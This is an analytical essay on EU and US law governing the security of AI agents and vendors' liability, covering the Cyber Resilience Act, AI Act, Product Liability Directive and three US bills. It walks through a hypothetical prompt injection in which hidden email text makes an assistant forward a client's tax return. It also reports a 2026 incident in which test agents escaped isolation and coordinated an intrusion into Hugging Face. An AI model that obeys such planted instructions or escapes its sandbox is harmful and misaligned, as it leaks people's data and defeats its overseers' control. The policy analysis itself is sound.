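Most manufacturers will assess their own products under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Some categories face stricter procedures, including general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes, whose makers will need an outside assessment unless they apply suitable official standards. National authorities can demand corrections or order a product off the market. Manufacturers that break the essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

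Whether the Act covers an AI product depends on how the vendor delivers it. The Act covers an assistant that customers install on a laptop. It also covers a remote model that the assistant needs to work, if the vendor designed that model or had it built under its responsibility. If the model belongs to another company, the vendor must still account for the risk of relying on it. The Act generally does not cover a service that people use only through a website. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires many cloud providers to manage security across their organisations, but it does not set the same requirements for individual products. The vendors of two email agents with the same weakness could therefore have different legal duties because only one of the agents comes with an app.

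Read literally, the Act could also ban most language-model agents that process outside text. Where the risk assessment shows that the requirement applies, a manufacturer may only sell a product "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The definition of a vulnerability includes a susceptibility that an attacker can exploit, and prompt injection is well known and has no complete fix. It would be more workable to judge the product as a whole, so that a model's susceptibility counts as exploitable only if an attacker could use it to do harm in practice. That would push vendors to restrict their agents' permissions. Regulators and courts have not yet settled which reading applies.

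### Security duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers fewer products but names specific attacks on AI models. High-risk systems include those used to screen job applicants or assess borrowers' credit, but usually not ordinary AI office assistants. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of cybersecurity and, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned data, manipulated inputs and attacks that extract confidential information. The Act does not name prompt injection, but its broader duty to resist attempts to change a system's outputs or behaviour plainly covers it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system in use. Many providers will assess their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

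Separate duties apply to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must test them against attack, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the infrastructure it runs on. The European Commission enforces these duties and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. A code of practice from July 2025 offers developers one way to show compliance, but its security chapter deals largely with preventing the theft of models. This helps protect the public from misuse of a stolen model, but does much less to protect a company from an AI agent that sends its files to outsiders.

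Some high-risk AI systems are also products under the Cyber Resilience Act. If such a system meets that Act's essential requirements, and its declaration of conformity shows this, the law treats it as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement too. The vendor must still satisfy the AI Act's other rules, such as those on accuracy. Amendments in 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August that year.

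| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act reporting |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts |

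### What "appropriate" security means for a language model

Both EU laws leave the details to harmonised standards. These are official technical standards, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on AI cybersecurity for the AI Act, but the work has run late, and the Commission gave missing standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The allied agencies' May 2026 guidance on agents also warned of "the immaturity of relevant standards".

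ETSI's EN 304 223 is the closest existing answer to what counts as appropriate security. It sets out what a developer should do, including threat assessment and security testing, but does not specify how strong the test attacks must be or how many may succeed. Attack success rates depend heavily on the test, as Anthropic's results showed, so a vendor could follow the standard's process and still have little idea whether a regulator would consider its product's security appropriate.

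### Whether commitments or mandates change what vendors do

The best evidence on voluntary AI commitments concerns an earlier set, the eight promises that the White House obtained from 16 companies in 2023 and 2024. One was to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A low score means that outsiders could not verify the promise, but it does not prove that a company did nothing, because companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret.

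Good security does not always depend on a legal duty. Attacks on Anthropic's models became much less successful during 2026, although no law limited their success rate. Pressure from customers worried about agents may have been enough. However, Anthropic chose which results to publish, and a vendor with worse results could have withheld them.

The closest evidence on binding rules comes from connected consumer devices. Surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that about one manufacturer in ten had a public process for reporting flaws in 2018, when Britain published its voluntary code. The share was still only about a quarter in 2023, then rose to just over a third in 2024, when Britain's binding law took effect. The timing suggests that the law helped, but the surveys covered manufacturers worldwide and had no comparison group, and EU rules were also on the way. Most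 manufacturers still had no such process in 2024, and having one does not make a device harder to attack.

There is no comparable evidence for AI products. The US government withdrew its attestation rule without publishing an evaluation of the rule's effect on security, and most of the EU's duties do not yet apply.

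## How liability for AI security flaws would work

In a hypothetical case, a small accountancy firm in the United States buys an email assistant from an AI vendor. A stranger sends the firm an email containing hidden white text that instructs the assistant to forward the most recent tax return in the mailbox. When an accountant asks for a summary of the morning's email, the assistant also forwards the return. Criminals use it to borrow money in a client's name, which costs her $15,000. The firm, as the deployer, spends $25,000 investigating the leak and warning its other clients. The vendor pays nothing. Its licence disclaims liability to the firm, and the economic loss rule would probably defeat a claim by the client.

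### Schneier's case for liability

The security expert Bruce Schneier has argued that software is insecure partly because vendors don't bear the losses from security failures. A vendor pays the full cost of securing its product, but most of the harm from a failure falls on customers and the people whose data they hold, which economists call an externality. A vendor that ignores this harm can ship sooner and charge less than a careful rival, and buyers rarely know enough to tell the two apart. If the vendor had to pay for the harm, it would have a reason to prevent it. Schneier (2023), in *New National Cybersecurity Strategy*, wrote that he had been advocating making vendors pay "since at least 2003".

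In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) applies a related principle to AI. He argues that AI agents act for whoever deploys them, and that the law should treat them that way. A company is responsible for contracts its employees sign and errors its writers make. Excusing the company when an AI does the same work would reward it for replacing people. Most of his examples involve false statements, such as a discount that Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised, but the principle extends to the leak, because the firm would have been responsible if an accountant had sent the tax return to a stranger.

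Under this principle, the client can claim against the accountancy firm for the leak, although the firm can only restrict the assistant's access and cannot repair the model. The vendor would pay only if the firm could recover the money from it, and the licence removes the firm's right to do so.

### A confirmation step under the negligence test

US courts often judge negligence by weighing a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. If the precaution would stop only some of the harm, the court should compare B with the reduction in expected loss.

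Suppose one in every 200 of the vendor's customers has a leak each year, with an average loss of $40,000. The expected loss is then 0.5% × $40,000, or $200 per customer per year. The vendor could make the assistant ask for confirmation before it sends a file to an address the customer has never used, or before it sends any email. The table is based on each confirmation prompt taking six seconds of a worker's time, at $60 an hour.

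| Per customer, per year | Files to new addresses | Every email |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 300 | 6,000 |
| Cost of staff time | $30 | $600 |
| Vendor's cost | $20 | $20 |
| Total cost | $50 | $620 |
| Share of leaks stopped | 80% | 40% |
| Expected loss prevented | $160 | $80 |

Leaving out the narrow step would be negligent, because it costs $50 and prevents $160 of loss. The law would not require the broader step, which costs far more and prevents less loss because people who see prompts all day stop reading them.

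The answer depends on the estimates. The narrow step is worth its cost only if the yearly chance of a leak exceeds about one in 640. A court would struggle to estimate that chance because test results vary so much with the attacker. The figures also illustrate Schneier's argument. A vendor that omits the step saves $20 per customer and bears none of the $160. It may also gain sales, because users dislike interruptions.

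### Industry's objections

Trade groups would rather leave security to contracts and voluntary practice. BSA, which represents makers of business software, published a Framework for Secure Software in 2019, and the US Chamber of Commerce has long promoted NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework. When the EU revised its product liability law, BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) argued against extending strict liability to stand-alone software. Opponents of liability argue mainly that it would have harmful side effects.

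Courts could hold vendors liable for missing a standard that nobody has defined. A court could decide fairly easily between the two designs in the table, but it would be much harder to judge a precaution that costs $150 and prevents an estimated $160 in harm. Courts have faced similar uncertainty about doctors and engineers, and have worked out standards for them case by case. Software lacks a defined standard partly because courts have decided few such cases. Disclaimers and the economic loss rule stop most claims before a judge considers what the vendor did.

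A judgment that a large company could absorb might bankrupt a start-up, and volunteers who give code away have no revenue to pay for insurance. The argument for protecting volunteers is strong, since they sell nothing and cannot control who builds on their work. Lawmakers can place the duty on the company that sells the finished product, as the Biden administration proposed in 2023. A general exemption for small vendors is harder to defend, because the client loses $15,000 whatever the vendor's size, and a start-up can sell an agent that reads thousands of mailboxes. A cap on damages or compulsory insurance would limit the vendor's risk while still allowing the client to claim some compensation.

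Liability might also make vendors more secretive. Anthropic publishes the rates at which attacks on its models succeed, and a claimant's lawyer could use those rates as evidence in court. US federal evidence rules generally prevent a claimant from using a later fix to prove that the earlier product was defective, but they do not exclude test results from before the attack. This is a serious objection to liability unless lawmakers address it. They could make publication a condition of a safe harbour, or require reports from every vendor, as the EU now does for vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

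Finally, vendors can argue that the criminal is at fault. But the criminal is often anonymous and abroad, so blaming only him leaves the client with nobody to sue. LawAI, a legal research institute, told US senators that existing law will do too little to deter criminal misuse of AI. Under US tort law, a defendant who had a duty to guard against a crime cannot escape liability by blaming the criminal, but courts have been slow to impose such a duty on software makers. Vendors have a better defence when the deployer's choices contributed to the loss. If the accountancy firm had turned off a confirmation step despite a clear warning, it should bear much of the loss, but the vendor cannot use this defence if it never provided the step.

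### Defining the vendor's duty

Scholars have tried to make the standard more predictable. *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Messieh, 2024) traces decades of arguments over how to structure software liability.

In a 2024 paper for Lawfare, James Dempsey of Stanford proposed a floor and a safe harbour for liability. The floor would be a list of known bad practices, such as default passwords. A vendor whose product contained one would be liable for the resulting harm, without any debate about what was reasonable. The safe harbour would protect vendors that followed rigorous development practices from claims over flaws that are hard to detect. For flaws between the floor and the safe harbour, a court would decide whether the product was defective.

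The floor helps the client only if its list covers the email assistant's flaw, and lists written for ordinary software would not. Lawmakers could make the vendor liable to her by adding an entry for agents that read strangers' messages, have access to private files and can send those files anywhere without confirmation. Without such an entry, the vendor would claim the safe harbour and produce its threat assessments and test records. That claim should fail. The safe harbour is for flaws that careful developers might miss, not for weaknesses that a vendor knew of and left unguarded, and the assistant's susceptibility to hidden instructions was easy to detect.

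The wording of a safe harbour therefore matters. Some state bills would protect companies that follow practices such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*. The framework is a general guide to managing AI risks, so a vendor could follow it in good faith and still leave out the confirmation step.

Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky, law professors at Fordham University, argued in a 2023 paper for Lawfare that product liability's concept of a defect fits insecure software. Under product liability, the court examines the product instead of the vendor's conduct. In many US states, a claimant alleging a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The client's lawyer would propose the same assistant with the narrow confirmation step, which would cost $50 and save $160. These figures are the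 same as for negligence, but the lawyer would not need to find out what the vendor's engineers knew or how they worked, and the vendor could not defend itself by showing that its process was good.

This approach requires courts to treat AI software as a product, and some have begun to. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that in Garcia v. Character.AI, a court let a design defect claim proceed over a chatbot app that had allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide. But that claim concerned a death. The economic loss rule would still apply to a claim over a stolen tax return, so neither proposal would help the client much unless a statute set the rule aside.

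### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has already made software vendors strictly liable for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Software counts as a product whether customers install it or use it through the cloud, and the Directive's preamble includes AI systems. The Directive therefore covers an assistant that runs only on a website, which the Cyber Resilience Act generally does not. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.

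A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. To decide this, courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, any ability it has to keep learning after release, and relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity.

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive eases each task:

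- Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence.
- The court must presume a defect if the vendor withholds that evidence, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The vendor may rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product came onto the market, unless an update or a missing security update within the vendor's control caused the defect. In most member states, the vendor can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This would not help the maker of the email assistant, since prompt injection is well known. The vendor cannot disclaim liability in its licence, and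 its liability is not reduced because a criminal exploited the flaw.

If the firm and its client were in an EU country, the client would have a strong case on all these points, but the Directive would probably still give her nothing for the leak. It compensates individuals for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. The criminals copied her tax return but did not destroy or corrupt the original. Her $15,000 loss is purely financial, and according to the preamble, neither such losses nor breaches of privacy trigger liability by themselves. The accountancy firm cannot claim its $25,000 either, because only individuals have a right to compensation.

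If hidden text instead made a private user's assistant delete her family photographs, the lost data would be covered. The client might also have a claim if the leak caused a recognised psychiatric illness.

Her better route is the EU's data protection law, which lets individuals claim for financial loss and distress when an organisation breaks it. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that fear of misuse after a cyberattack can count as damage, and that the organisation holding the data must prove its security was adequate. But her claim would usually be against the accountancy firm. The vendor would be liable only if it had broken its own duties as a data processor or ignored the firm's instructions.

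The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have closed part of this gap by helping people and companies bring fault-based claims under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's proven fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. National law would have decided which losses counted, so the directive could have helped with claims for financial loss in some countries. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Fault-based claims still depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

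### The 2026 intrusions

The latest American proposals followed a different kind of incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found more than 1,200 agents exchanging over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them carried out the attack. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that AI companies have since disclosed other intrusions, including some into government websites.

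In these incidents the company's own agent was the intruder. The victim had bought nothing from the company, so no licence limited its rights, and there was no deployer or outside criminal to share the blame. In the email case, by contrast, the vendor had sold the assistant to the customer, and an outsider used it to attack that customer.

The legal gaps differ too. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University told senators in September that hacking laws may fail against AI agents because prosecutors must prove intent, a standard written for humans. The person who attacked the accountancy firm had intent, but the client cannot find him, and the law gives her little claim against the vendor.

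The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Legal experts said, however, that few precedents settle who pays or how careful a developer must be (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Ohm was more hopeful that courts could adapt old tort principles to AI. But the courts' record on ordinary software is not encouraging, at least where the loss is financial.

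### Three US bills

None of the main proposals in Congress has become law.

| Proposal | Who could claim | Standard for the developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, groups of individuals, federal and state attorneys general | Negligence, breach of an express promise, or strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley-Murphy) | Federal and state attorneys general, and probably hacking victims | Failure to take reasonable steps to prevent hacking by an agent that the developer knew, or should have known, could hack | Introduced in the Senate, about 1 October 2026 |
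| CLAIM Act | Third parties harmed by an AI agent | Liability even with reasonable care | House discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would help the accountancy firm's client most. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so the economic loss rule would no longer be an obstacle to her claim. The bill would also make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable. She could argue that the confirmation step was a reasonable alternative design, and the vendor could not avoid liability just by showing it had complied with safety regulations. The firm would generally be dropped from the case if the vendor was solvent and within the court's jurisdiction, unless the firm had substantially modified the assistant or intentionally misused it.

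The bill has drafting weaknesses. It defines a claimant as any person, including a company, but lets only individuals and attorneys general sue, so the firm might not recover its $25,000. It has no exemption for open-source developers, and its definition of an AI system covers much ordinary software. It would also apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm occurred earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. Vendors would face claims over products they had designed and priced under the old rules.

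The Hawley-Murphy bill targets agents that hack. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to impose criminal and civil liability on both developers and operators, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). This would be a marked change, since the Act currently rules out civil claims under it for negligent software design. The bill would probably not help the client, because the assistant had permission to read the firm's mailbox and only sent an email.

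*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The client may well qualify as a third party because she had no contract with the vendor, but the firm, as a customer, may not. She would not need to prove carelessness, because the draft would hold developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

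Strict liability would make the vendor bear the losses from leaks that reasonable precautions don't stop, which victims bear under negligence. The narrow confirmation step cuts the expected loss from $200 to $40 per customer. The vendor would bear that remaining $40 and probably raise its price by about as much. Victims could claim compensation from the vendor, and the vendor would gain from any precaution it found that cost less than the losses it prevented. But a customer with nothing sensitive in its mailbox might pay the same increase as a law firm, unless the vendor could tell the two apart and charge them differently.
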